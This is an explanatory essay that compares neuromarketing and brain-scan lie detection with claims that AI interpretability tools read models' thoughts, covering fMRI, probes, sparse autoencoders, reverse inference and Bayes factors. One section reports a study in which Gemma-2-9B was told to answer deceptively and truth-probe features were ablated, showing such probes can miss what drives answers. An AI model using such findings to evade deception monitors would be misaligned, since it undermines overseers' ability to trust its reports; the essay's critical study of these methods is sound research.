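# What neuromarketing and brain-scan lie detection teach about claims to read AI models' thoughts

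## What do brain scans and AI interpretability tools measure?

Neuromarketing uses brain measurements to study how people respond to products and advertising. Brain-scan lie detection uses similar measurements to try to tell whether someone is lying. About twenty years ago, companies began promoting neuromarketing to advertisers and lie detection to courts, and some described their scans as a view of what a person really thought. An AI interpretability tool is any method that infers something about a model's processing from the numbers inside it. Companies now describe several of these tools in much the same way, as a means of seeing what a model thinks, believes or intends.

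Neither brain scanners nor interpretability tools record thoughts directly. Chandler (2025) explains in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* that brain data show blood flow, metabolism or electrical changes, and that someone must then infer a mental state from them. With a language model, the data are a long list of numbers, and inference is just as necessary. For example, a person in a scanner reads "Rome is the capital of France" and recognises that it is false, and a language model receives the same sentence as input. What could an observer measure in each, and what would the measurement establish?

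### What fMRI and EEG record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Aguirre explains the process in *Functional neuroimaging*. When neurons in one spot become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the neurons consume. Haemoglobin, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has slightly different magnetic properties depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. The scanner, a very strong magnet, detects the difference. Blood responds slowly, so the signal arrives late and lasts several seconds. It also spreads over several millimetres.

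The scanner divides the brain into tiny cubes called voxels, usually 0.5 to 3 millimetres on a side, and takes a reading from all of them every one to three seconds. Each voxel contains tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its reading reflects their combined activity. If the neurons in a voxel respond to "Rome is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of France" in different patterns but use the same total amount of oxygen, the voxel's reading may be identical for both sentences.

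A stronger fMRI signal can also mean different things. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, warns that the signal may not distinguish excitation of neurons from inhibition, and that it cannot easily separate work on a specific task from broader influences such as arousal and attention. In some animal recordings, the blood response stayed strong where neurons had stopped firing. Logothetis attributes these limits to the brain's organisation, so better scanners are unlikely to remove them. According to Aguirre, coffee before a scan can also markedly increase the signal, and ibuprofen can abolish it.

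Researchers still argue about how closely the BOLD signal follows oxygen use. Epp and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported that the two moved in opposite directions in about 40 percent of voxels. A reanalysis, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of that mismatch to noisy estimates of oxygen use. One of its reviewers replied that the reanalysis could not distinguish voxels with no change in oxygen use from voxels where the data were too weak to reveal one.

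Electroencephalography (EEG) is older, dating from the 1920s, and more direct. Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltage changes. *Predicting spiking activity from scalp EEG* explains that these changes come mainly from the synchronised activity of large numbers of neurons in the brain's outer layer. EEG follows events millisecond by millisecond, but the skull and scalp distort the electrical field, so it gives only a rough idea of where in the brain a signal began.

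The familiar fMRI image, a grey brain with coloured patches, is the result of a long calculation. To look for brain activity that accompanies the recognition of falsehood, a researcher would show a volunteer many false statements and many true ones, then compare the readings. The comparison is meant to subtract everything the two conditions share, such as reading the words and pressing a button, and leave only what differs. Researchers then test whether the difference at each voxel is larger than random variation would produce. With around 100,000 voxels, some will pass an ordinary test by chance, so researchers set a stricter threshold and discard whatever falls below it. They also usually blur the data, and they lay the surviving patches over a sharp anatomical scan from the same session.

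A coloured patch therefore means that the signal at this location differed between two conditions by more than a chosen cut-off, and the rest of the brain may have been active too. *Go Figure*, a critique of such images, points out that a cluster of activity one voxel too small for the cut-off does not appear at all. *Responsible Reporting*, a study of press coverage of brain imaging, quotes the neuroscientist Frank Leoné as saying that such an image "consists of 1 percent data and 99 percent statistics". The patch may also reflect something other than falsehood. False statements may be more surprising than true ones, or take longer to read, and subtracting one condition from the other would not remove either difference.

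### How a language model turns text into activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in many models. Each layer has two main parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at "France" can reflect the earlier word "Rome". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

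Neither block overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the arithmetic for one layer is:

new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the residual stream to a memory or communication channel that all the blocks share. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. For the text "Rome is the capital of France. True or false?", the token "False" should have a high probability.

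An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text, typically several thousand per token in the residual stream. A researcher with access to the model can copy all of these numbers exactly, whereas fMRI measures brain activity indirectly, from outside the skull, through delayed changes in blood oxygen.

The numbers have no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that individual units, or "neurons", often respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, so researchers may not find one that responds only to falsehood. They have had more success with directions, which are patterns spread over the whole list of numbers. Two widely used tools look for such patterns, one with labelled examples and one without.

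### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as true or false, from activations. To build one, a researcher runs many labelled statements through the model and saves the activation for each. Training then finds a set of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation *h*, and a constant *b*, so that the score

*w* · *h* + *b*

comes out positive for false statements and negative for true ones. The test is whether the score sorts statements that played no part in the training. Brain researchers use nearly the same procedure under the name multi-voxel pattern analysis: software learns the pattern across many voxels that goes with a known condition, then tries to recognise it in new scans.

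Researchers choose which property a probe is trained to detect, but the probe can score well by detecting something else. If the false statements in the training set mention rarer cities, a probe meant to detect falsehood may detect rare cities instead. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to prefer simple probes and to train a second one on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first one's accuracy is poor evidence that the activations contain the property.

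A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a small network that breaks activations into many features of which few are active at once. One half converts an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and the other half tries to rebuild *h* by adding up the directions in a dictionary *D* that the non-zero entries select. Training in the standard version minimises

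‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A person or another AI model names the features only after training, usually by collecting the passages that activate each one most and looking for what they have in common. A label such as "false statement" is thus a hypothesis about a feature. More recent tools, including natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, produce sentences or lists of words instead of scores.

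### Inference and error rates

Forward inference is reasoning from a known mental task to the brain activity it produces, and reverse inference is reasoning from observed internal activity to the mental state said to have produced it.

Researchers build a probe in the forward direction, using statements they already know to be true or false. Applying the probe to new text and concluding that the model has recognised a falsehood is a reverse inference. Its reliability depends on how often the same signal appears when the model has not recognised a falsehood, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship.

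A shop that checks banknotes can illustrate three terms used to interpret test results. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 notes are counterfeit. The base rate, which is how common a state is before any test is run, is then 1 percent. The shop's machine flags 9 of the 10 counterfeits, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90 percent. It leaves 891 of the 990 genuine notes unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is also 90 percent. But it flags the other 99 genuine notes, so a flagged note has only about a one in twelve chance of being counterfeit. If half of all notes were counterfeit, nine in ten flagged notes would be counterfeit. Buyers therefore need to know the base rate where a test will be used to interpret an advertised "90 percent accuracy".

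### Decoded, represented, used, believed

A test with very low error rates may still establish less than its name suggests. When a probe sorts true statements from false ones almost perfectly, people who report the result often confuse four claims: that an observer can decode falsehood from the signal, that the system represents falsehood, that the system uses that representation, and that the system believes the false statements are false.

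Decoding is the weakest claim and the easiest to test. It requires only that someone outside the system can predict the label from the signal better than chance. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe of a speech model that identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3 percent. These scores measure how available the information is to the probe, but not how much it shapes the model's internal state, so they don't show that the speaker's identity matters more to the model.

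Whether a system *represents* falsehood depends partly on what "represents" means. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of the term across several disciplines, describes a minimal sense in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and anything an observer can genuinely decode is represented by definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a stricter definition, in which an activation represents a property only if it correlates with the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property.

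If a model mistakenly treats "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false, a signal that represents falsehood for the model should appear when it processes that sentence, even though the sentence is true. The signal should also keep tracking what the model treats as false when the topic or wording changes, or when a "not" is inserted. Researchers can check these things without settling whether the signal affects the model's answer, which is a good reason to treat the model's use of the signal as a separate claim.

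Evidence that a model uses a piece of information normally requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation and observe how the model's output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with an existing truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, told it to answer deceptively, and used an SAE to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, which is far more than chance would give but still a small minority.

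Next, the team removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and random sets changed 1 percent. The gap narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5 when the team ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, so the result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. It also covers only one probe on one model. It shows that a feature can weigh heavily in the probe's score but have little effect on the answer. The probe may still be relevant to behaviour, since the team deliberately began with a direction already known to affect the model's answers. Even when removing a signal changes nothing, the model may still use that information, because it may hold the same information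 elsewhere.

To say that a model believes something is a stronger claim still. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that even minds with beliefs have many representational states that aren't beliefs. A novelist keeps track of which statements are false in a story, and uses that knowledge while writing, without believing the story. A model could likewise compute that a statement is false from a fictional character's point of view, or compute which answer its instructions call for. In the Gemma experiment, removing 16 of the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features affected the answers, but removing them pushed the model towards "False" rather than towards the correct answer. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like representation should meet four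 criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), and they argue against relying on any one alone. An intention to deceive would require more than a belief, since a system can produce a false sentence without aiming to mislead anyone.

The same four claims apply to the person in the scanner. A classifier might pick out false statements from voxel readings, but that wouldn't show that the brain uses the pattern the classifier found, let alone that the person believes a particular sentence is false. When a company presents a brain scan, a probe score or an altered answer as a view into a mind, readers can ask which of the four claims that evidence supports.

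## When does brain activity show what a person is thinking?

Russell Poldrack wrote in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) that nearly every brain-imaging paper, his own included, used reverse inference somewhere, usually to explain activity that nobody had predicted. Some papers made it their main argument. One team used fMRI to compare rats' brain activity while they suckled pups and while they received cocaine. The striatum, a region that responds to many kinds of reward, was more active during suckling, and the team concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". fMRI does not measure reward, so the team inferred it from what earlier studies had found in the same region.

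### The logic of reverse inference

Poldrack reduces this reasoning to three steps:

1. In this study, brain region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people used mental process X.
3. Therefore, people doing task A were using process X.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a water main may have burst. The argument would be valid if region Z were active *only* when people used process X, but brain regions are seldom that specialized. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, writes that many regions, perhaps most, take part in several different mental processes.

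When reviewers began to write of the "reverse inference fallacy", Poldrack objected. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), he pointed out that he had called the reasoning deductively invalid but potentially useful. A doctor who sees a fever and white spots on the tonsils suspects strep throat and is often right, though other illnesses cause the same signs. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak use, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong use, which gives grounds for accepting the hypothesis. The rat study gave a good reason to test whether rats would choose pups over cocaine. To demonstrate that they find pups more rewarding, it also needed to show how much the activity in the striatum raised the probability of that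 conclusion.

### Bayes' rule and Broca's area

Bayes' rule gives the probability in question:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The left side is the probability that a person is using a mental process, given activity in a certain region. On the right, P(activity | process) is how often the region is active when people use the process, which ordinary imaging experiments estimate. P(process) is the base rate, also called the prior. P(activity) is how often the region is active whatever people are doing. The larger P(activity) is, the weaker the evidence that activity in the region provides for the process.

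To quantify this, Poldrack used the well-known link in neuroscience between language and Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for comparisons that showed activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide in that area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
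| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 percent). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, which is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. If language and no language were equally likely beforehand, activity in the region raises the odds of language from 1:1 to 2.3:1, and its probability from 50 percent to 69 percent. By a convention that Poldrack credits to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong, so the activity was only weak evidence of language.

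A base rate of 50 percent is also too high in most cases. People mostly use reverse inference when the task wasn't designed to involve the process, and Poldrack notes that the base rate should then be fairly low. In BrainMap, 27 percent of the comparisons concerned language. The region was active in 365 comparisons, and 166 of those (45 percent) concerned language, so someone who saw the activity and guessed "language" would have been wrong more often than right.

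Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes. A cube 4 millimetres wide had a Bayes factor of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide had a factor of 1.7, so the smaller region was more selective. The table below combines these figures with three base rates and adds a row for a Bayes factor of 10, the threshold for "strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale. Each cell shows the probability, after the scan, that the process was taking place.

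| Bayes factor | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (40 mm cube) | 16% | 63% | 94% |
| 2.3 (20 mm cube) | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 4.5 (4 mm cube) | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |

Better selectivity helps most in the middle and left-hand columns. In the right-hand column, a nearly worthless signal yields a probability of 94 percent, but the probability was already 90 percent before the scan. A weak brain signal can therefore seem to confirm what a researcher or client already believed. The left-hand column matters more to anyone who hopes a scan will reveal something surprising, and there even strong evidence leaves the probability close to 50 percent.

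These figures are rough. Researchers usually draw Broca's area about the size of a 28-millimetre cube, so many published inferences probably rest on a less selective region than the one Poldrack tested. BrainMap's categories are also coarse, with "language" covering everything from letter shapes to grammar. Finer categories might show that part of the region is highly selective for something more specific.

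### "You Love Your iPhone. Literally"

In September 2011, the *New York Times* published *You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (Lindstrom, 2011), an opinion piece by the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom. It described an experiment he had run with MindSign Neuromarketing, a firm that scanned consumers' brains for business clients. Lindstrom wanted to know whether iPhones were addictive. Eight men and eight women, aged 18 to 25, watched video of a ringing and vibrating iPhone and separately listened to the sound. He was most struck by a "flurry of activation" in the insular cortex, or insula, a fold of tissue beneath the side of the brain, which he linked to love and compassion. He concluded that the participants did not show the classic signs of addiction but instead "loved their iPhones."

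Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter to the newspaper. In the unedited version (Poldrack 2011, *NYT Letter to the Editor*), they wrote that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making its activity is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones. On his blog, Poldrack added that the best-known imaging studies of love, by Helen Fisher and colleagues, had found activity in the brain's reward areas but not in the insula. If so, the second step of Lindstrom's argument was doubtful even apart from the logical gap.

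The figure of one third comes from *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011), which analyzed 3,489 studies. Poldrack's later lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, cite the same analysis for a lower number: some voxels in the insula are active in up to 20 percent of studies. The figures may differ because the first covers activity anywhere in the front of the insula and the second covers activity at a single voxel.

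Either figure limits how much Lindstrom could have learned from the scans. If love always activates the insula, so that P(activity | love) is 1, and the insula is active a third of the time, then by Bayes' rule seeing that activity triples the probability of love. Someone who initially saw a 5 percent chance that a ringtone would arouse love could raise that to at most 15 percent, or 25 percent if the insula is active only a fifth of the time. These limits are approximate because imaging studies are not a representative sample of mental life. When a reader raised this point on his blog, the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni agreed, though he thought it made no difference in this case.

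Yarkoni (2011), in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, also argued that the insula responds to almost anything that catches a person's attention. He would be surprised if any picture or sound failed to activate it, so the result may show only that people notice a ringing phone. He thought the experiment could not have shown whether people were addicted to their phones either, because doctors define addiction by its effects on a person's life. For example, someone who has lost their job, family and friends to drinking is an alcoholic regardless of what a brain scan shows.

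In November 2007, the New York Times published "This Is Your Brain on Politics", in which researchers interpreted brain scans of voters looking at pictures of presidential candidates. When people who disliked John Edwards saw his picture, their insula became more active, and the article took this as a sign of disgust. Seventeen neuroscientists, including Poldrack, wrote to the newspaper to object. Within four years, the same opinion pages had published another article that took insula activity as a sign of love.

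Lindstrom defended himself in a comment that Poldrack preserved with *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times* (2011), writing that MindSign had used "standardized answering methods and completely reproducible results". Another commenter, the neuroscientist Jared Van Snellenberg, answered that no standard method existed for telling from fMRI data whether someone was in love. He noted that a region called the fusiform gyrus, which responds to faces, becomes active when people see pictures of their mothers and also when they see pictures of President Obama. By Lindstrom's reasoning, this would mean that people think Obama is their mother. As far as Yarkoni could tell, Lindstrom had not published the iPhone study, so nobody outside the project could check its result.

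### Narrowing the alternatives

Lindstrom was deciding between two explanations, addiction and love, and some philosophers think that a choice between two rivals requires less of the evidence than Poldrack's analysis suggests. Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that the region need not be selective at all. What matters is the ratio

P(activity | process 1) / P(activity | process 2)

If a brain region is active in 60 percent of tasks that involve one process, 15 percent of tasks that involve another, and a third of all tasks, its activity is generally weak evidence of the first process. But if a psychologist has two theories of how people do a task, one involving the first process and the other involving the second, activity in the region favours the first theory by four to one. Psychologists often have two such theories, so Machery's defence covers a good deal of real research.

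The psychologist can't conclude from the ratio that either theory is true, because it can favour one even when both are wrong. Philosophers call this the best of a bad lot. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing the two probabilities, and Lindstrom gave no figures for how often love or addiction activates the insula. Fisher's results suggest that love may not, and Poldrack's slides list craving among the states associated with insula activity. Nothing in the op-ed rules out that the scans were better evidence for addiction than for love. Lindstrom's two candidates also left out attention, which is probably the most likely explanation.

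The psychologist Florian Hutzler made a related defence of reverse inference, based on the task the person in the scanner is doing. The experimenter knows the task, which rules out many explanations in advance. Activity linked to many mental processes across the whole literature may indicate only one or two during a reading test. Hutzler therefore proposed calculating the probability that a process is occurring from studies that used the same task. Poldrack accepted the analysis but thought it proved his own point, because researchers almost never make reverse inferences that way. They make them where no body of similar studies exists. Lindstrom's ringing iPhone study is an example. A lie-detection test with a fixed question format comes closer to meeting Hutzler's conditions, at least in the laboratory.

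Researchers can also support an inference from brain activity with evidence from outside the scanner. Poldrack's 2006 paper describes an experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas and inferred from the activity that some dilemmas engaged emotion more than others. The team also measured how long people took to answer. When the dilemma was personal, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to call the act appropriate than to call it inappropriate. The pattern reversed for impersonal dilemmas. Greene's team took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. This is also an inference, since response times can have many causes, but the scans and the response times together support the conclusion better than either does alone.

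### Measuring selectivity with thousands of studies

The arguments so far depend on how selective a brain region is, and measuring that requires data from hundreds of other tasks, more than any single experiment can supply. Yarkoni and colleagues built Neurosynth, the system behind their 2011 analysis, to gather this data from published research. The software searched the full text of thousands of papers, recorded which terms each paper used often, such as "pain" or "working memory", and copied the brain coordinates from its tables. It could then estimate, for any spot in the brain, both the probability of activity given a term and the probability of the term given activity. For the second estimate, the team set every term's base rate at 50 percent so that popular research topics would not get higher probabilities just because more papers covered them.

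The two directions gave different maps. Several frontal regions were consistently active in studies of pain and emotion. Yet activity there made it *less* likely that a study was about pain or emotion, because those regions were active even more often in studies of other topics. Someone who knew only the pain studies would have wrongly taken this activity as evidence of pain.

*Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition* (Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues, 2012) applied the method to the insula, using a database that had grown to about 4,400 studies. It divided the insula into three parts, each with its own network of connected regions, and compared each network's map with Neurosynth's maps for 200 topics. The network around the upper front part was active in almost every kind of task. Its map had a correlation of 0.47 with the forward map for emotion, but −0.17 with the reverse map.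 The network around the lower front part had a correlation of 0.49 with the reverse map for emotion. So the insula is too large to treat as a single region, and some of it is more informative than the signatories' figure of one third suggests. This doesn't support Lindstrom's claim, because he reported no finer location than the insula. Chang and colleagues also warn that their method can detect broad categories such as emotion but can do little to distinguish disgust from fear.

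### Does decoding solve the problem?

A classifier that uses activity from the whole brain can identify mental states better than one that uses any single region. Yarkoni and colleagues trained a whole-brain classifier on the published studies, then used it to label scans of 281 people as working memory, emotion or pain. The people had done a memory task, looked at unpleasant photographs or felt painful heat.

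| State | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 94% | 80% | 4.7 |
| Emotion | 70% | 86% | 5 |
| Pain | 65% | 98% | 33 |

The last column is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 100 percent minus the specificity. All three values are higher than the 2.3 that Poldrack found for Broca's area, and the value for pain is strong evidence by Jeffreys's convention. The classifier reached these values without being trained on any of the people it was tested on.

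But every scan in this test showed memory, emotion or pain. The classifier would have given one of those three labels to a scan of someone listening to a ringtone, because it had no other options. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, note that high decoding accuracy often reflects a short list of options. They also describe attempts to lengthen the list. One classifier identified which of eight tasks a new person was doing with more than 80 percent accuracy, and another achieved more than 50 percent with 26 comparisons between tasks. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, went further towards open-ended decoding with a system that can also use prior information. An accuracy figure applies to the set of alternatives used to measure it, which is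 another form of Hutzler's defence.

Two philosophers, Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan, argue that decoding avoids the old difficulty because a classifier learns to tell two patterns of activity apart within one experiment, so nobody has to assume what a region does in other experiments. Weiskopf replies that this confuses what he calls predictive reverse inference, in which activity only has to be a reliable sign of a mental process, with functional reverse inference, in which the activity has to be how the brain carries out that process. Doctors use a blood marker, haemoglobin A1C, to detect diabetes without supposing that the marker is the disease. Similarly, Weiskopf writes, a brain pattern might predict deception well enough to be useful in court without being the intention to deceive.

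It is easy to overlook the difference between predicting a choice from brain activity and showing what that activity does. In one experiment that Weiskopf discusses, people chose freely whether to add or subtract some numbers. A classifier predicted the choice with 59 percent accuracy from activity four seconds before they were aware of having decided, and the researchers concluded that two brain regions encode intentions before the conscious decision. With two equally common options, 59 percent accuracy corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.4. Even with perfect accuracy, the conclusion would need the assumption that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents the information. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named this assumption the decoder's dictum and reject it, because a classifier may use information that the brain never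 uses. Tiwari and colleagues found the same gap between decodable information and used information in a language model.

Weiskopf describes several ways a classifier can succeed for the wrong reason. If two tasks require different button presses, the classifier may tell them apart by activity in the regions that control movement. A classifier may also use a region only to cancel noise. Suppose that region A's reading is a signal plus some noise, *s* + *n*, and that region B's reading is the same noise alone, *n*. Subtracting B from A leaves *s*, so the classifier gives B a large negative weight, although B contains no information about the mental state. Weiskopf cites a worked example in which the uninformative region receives twice the weight of the informative one. A brain map coloured by these weights would highlight the wrong place, and the weights of a probe on a language model can mislead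 in the same way.

The weights can also be unstable. In another study he cites, the settings that raised accuracy from 50 percent to about 72 percent also reduced the correlation between the resulting weight maps from 0.5 to zero, so the most accurate classifier was the least informative about where in the brain the difference lay. Information can also be present when a classifier fails to decode it. Single electrodes can recover the identity of a face from a macaque's visual cortex where pattern analysis of fMRI cannot, plausibly because the neurons that respond alike are not grouped closely enough.

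The most sweeping critique, *Mental state decoders* (2024) in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argues that fMRI decoders reveal little about how the brain works because they cannot separate a mechanism from its by-products. It also argues that, for logical and ethical reasons, they probably cannot guide real-world decisions. The first claim is close to Weiskopf's and is hard to answer with better accuracy alone. But it does not support the second, because a by-product can be an excellent predictor, as smoke is of fire. Weiskopf counts brain-computer interfaces and the detection of consciousness in unresponsive patients among decoding's practical successes.

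Even when a brain scan is used only for prediction, Bayes' rule means that the reliability of a positive result depends on how common the condition is. One of the best results in Weiskopf's survey is a classifier that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity. If one in twenty people tested were in pain, only about 41 percent of its positive results would be correct. Even that figure assumes that the other nineteen were feeling something as easy to distinguish from pain as harmless warmth.

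## Did neuromarketing deliver what it sold?

Neuromarketing firms have sold advertisers forecasts of what people will buy and descriptions of what they secretly feel. An advertiser can check a forecast against later sales, but a description of hidden feelings is much harder to check, because the firms' selling point was that consumers couldn't report those feelings themselves. With both products, the advertiser also had to ask whether a questionnaire could have provided the same information for less money.

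### The first firms

Marketers were measuring people's bodily responses long before they had brain scanners. *The emergence of neuromarketing investigated through online public communications (2002–2008)* (Levallois, Smidts and Wouters, 2019) describes pupil measurements of people watching advertisements in the 1970s and EEG studies of television commercials in the 1980s. The earliest use of the word "neuromarketing" in the paper's collection of documents is in a June 2002 press release from the BrightHouse Institute for Thought Sciences, a company in Atlanta. BrightHouse rented fMRI scanners from Emory University's medical facilities for $550 to $1,000 an hour and charged clients between $50,000 and $250,000 for a study of 12 to 30 people. It announced that the scans would reveal "how a consumer is actually evaluating a product".

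*Forbes* ran a cover story on the new business in September 2003. Two months later a consumer group, Commercial Alert, complained to Emory's president that the university was using its scanners "not to heal, but to sell products". According to *Advertising Age*, the campaign led to the neuromarketing group's closure. "Brain scam?", a 2004 editorial in *Nature Neuroscience*, warned businesses that researchers understood too little about how brains make choices for such studies to be worth large sums.

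A 2006 test on Super Bowl commercials shows what the editors were worried about. FKF Applied Research, the company behind the scans of voters in "This Is Your Brain on Politics", and the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni scanned five people watching that year's advertisements. Iacoboni singled out a beer commercial that had activated "mirror neuron" areas, which are active both when people do something and when they watch someone else do it. He suggested that the activity might be empathy or an imagined sip of beer. "Whatever it is," he wrote, "it seems a good brain response to the ad". Roger Dooley, a businessman who blogs about neuromarketing, found that the experiment's ranking of the commercials disagreed with market data.

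### Coke and Pepsi

Much of the industry's scientific prestige came from an academic experiment. In 2004 Samuel McClure, Read Montague and colleagues published a study of people drinking Coke and Pepsi in an fMRI scanner. Montague had wanted a project that his daughter, a high school student working in his laboratory for the summer, could follow. They chose the Pepsi Challenge, an advertising campaign in which people tasted both drinks without labels.

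A later review, *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, summarises the results. All the participants had said they preferred one of the two drinks, but their stated preferences had no significant relationship to their choices in blind tasting. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, followed their blind-tasting preferences rather than their stated ones. When the researchers revealed that a drink was Coke, people liked it more, and activity rose in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people take context into account. Pepsi's name had no such effect. In a follow-up by other researchers, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not change their preference when they saw the Coke label. This is stronger evidence than a scan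 alone because it suggests that the brand's effect depends on this region.

The tastings alone showed that a brand name changes what people prefer. The scans added information about where in the brain this happens, which interests neuroscientists but does not tell a company which of two campaigns to run. *A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) points out that the experiment left open whether anyone could predict a brand's effectiveness in advance. The experiment still became the industry's favourite citation. Levallois and colleagues found references to it in 148 of the 1,221 news items in their collection.

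### Scores that clients could not check

By 2010 the industry was selling mostly scores. Sands Research offered a "Neuro-Engagement Score". Innerscope combined skin conductance, heart rate, breathing and movement into a measure of "emotional engagement". MSW/LAB had an EEG-based "Relevance index" that was supposed to predict whether viewers identified with the people in an advertisement. The ratings company Nielsen part-owned another firm, NeuroFocus, from 2008 and later bought it outright. NeuroFocus's chief executive, A. K. Pradeep, told the trade publication Research Live in *Joining Nielsen is like ‘having a rocket strapped to our backs’* that researchers had until then tried to make sense of consumers' words. "Now we look at consumers' silences," he said. Nielsen already knew what people watched and bought, and NeuroFocus was supposed to explain why.

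Members of the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, were buying these services without being able to judge them, so the foundation organised a review called the NeuroStandards Collaboration Project. *Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011) describes it in detail. Eight vendors tested the same eight television commercials, from companies such as Campbell Soup and General Motors, using their usual methods and sample sizes. Twelve academics with no ties to neuromarketing vendors, including Poldrack, assessed the vendors' reports in their own areas of expertise. A panel of four senior academics then reviewed the reports and assessments, and questioned each vendor at a retreat in January 2011.

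Many of the reviewers' criticisms would apply to any bad market research. Studies usually had fewer than 100 participants and sometimes as few as 20. Vendors defended these small samples by arguing that people's brains respond alike and that each person supplied many measurements. The reviewers rejected both arguments, since a thousand readings from one viewer reveal little about how much viewers differ. Most studies also lacked an experimental comparison. A researcher can test whether a scene or a piece of music matters by showing one group the commercial with it and another group the commercial without it. Vendors typically tested a single version and then explained the peaks and troughs in the readings.

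Vendors often combined several measurements into a score using a secret formula, and the reviewers wanted evidence for the combined score even when each measurement had scientific support. Several vendors refused to disclose information that the reviewers considered important, even though the reviewers had signed confidentiality agreements. When asked for validation, vendors said their conclusions correlated well with their clients' measures of success. The reviewers wanted peer-reviewed research and proof that a repeated test would give the same result.

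NeuroFocus did not take part. In Research Live's *NeuroFocus announces own neuromarketing guidelines*, Pradeep said that peer review had already put his scientists' reputation "beyond question", and he offered to share the company's own standards. He later told Research Live that all of NeuroFocus's algorithms came from published research and that the company had certification from an institutional review board. Such boards protect research participants, so their approval is not evidence that a score measures emotion. The reviewers' point about combined measures also applies to measures built from published algorithms.

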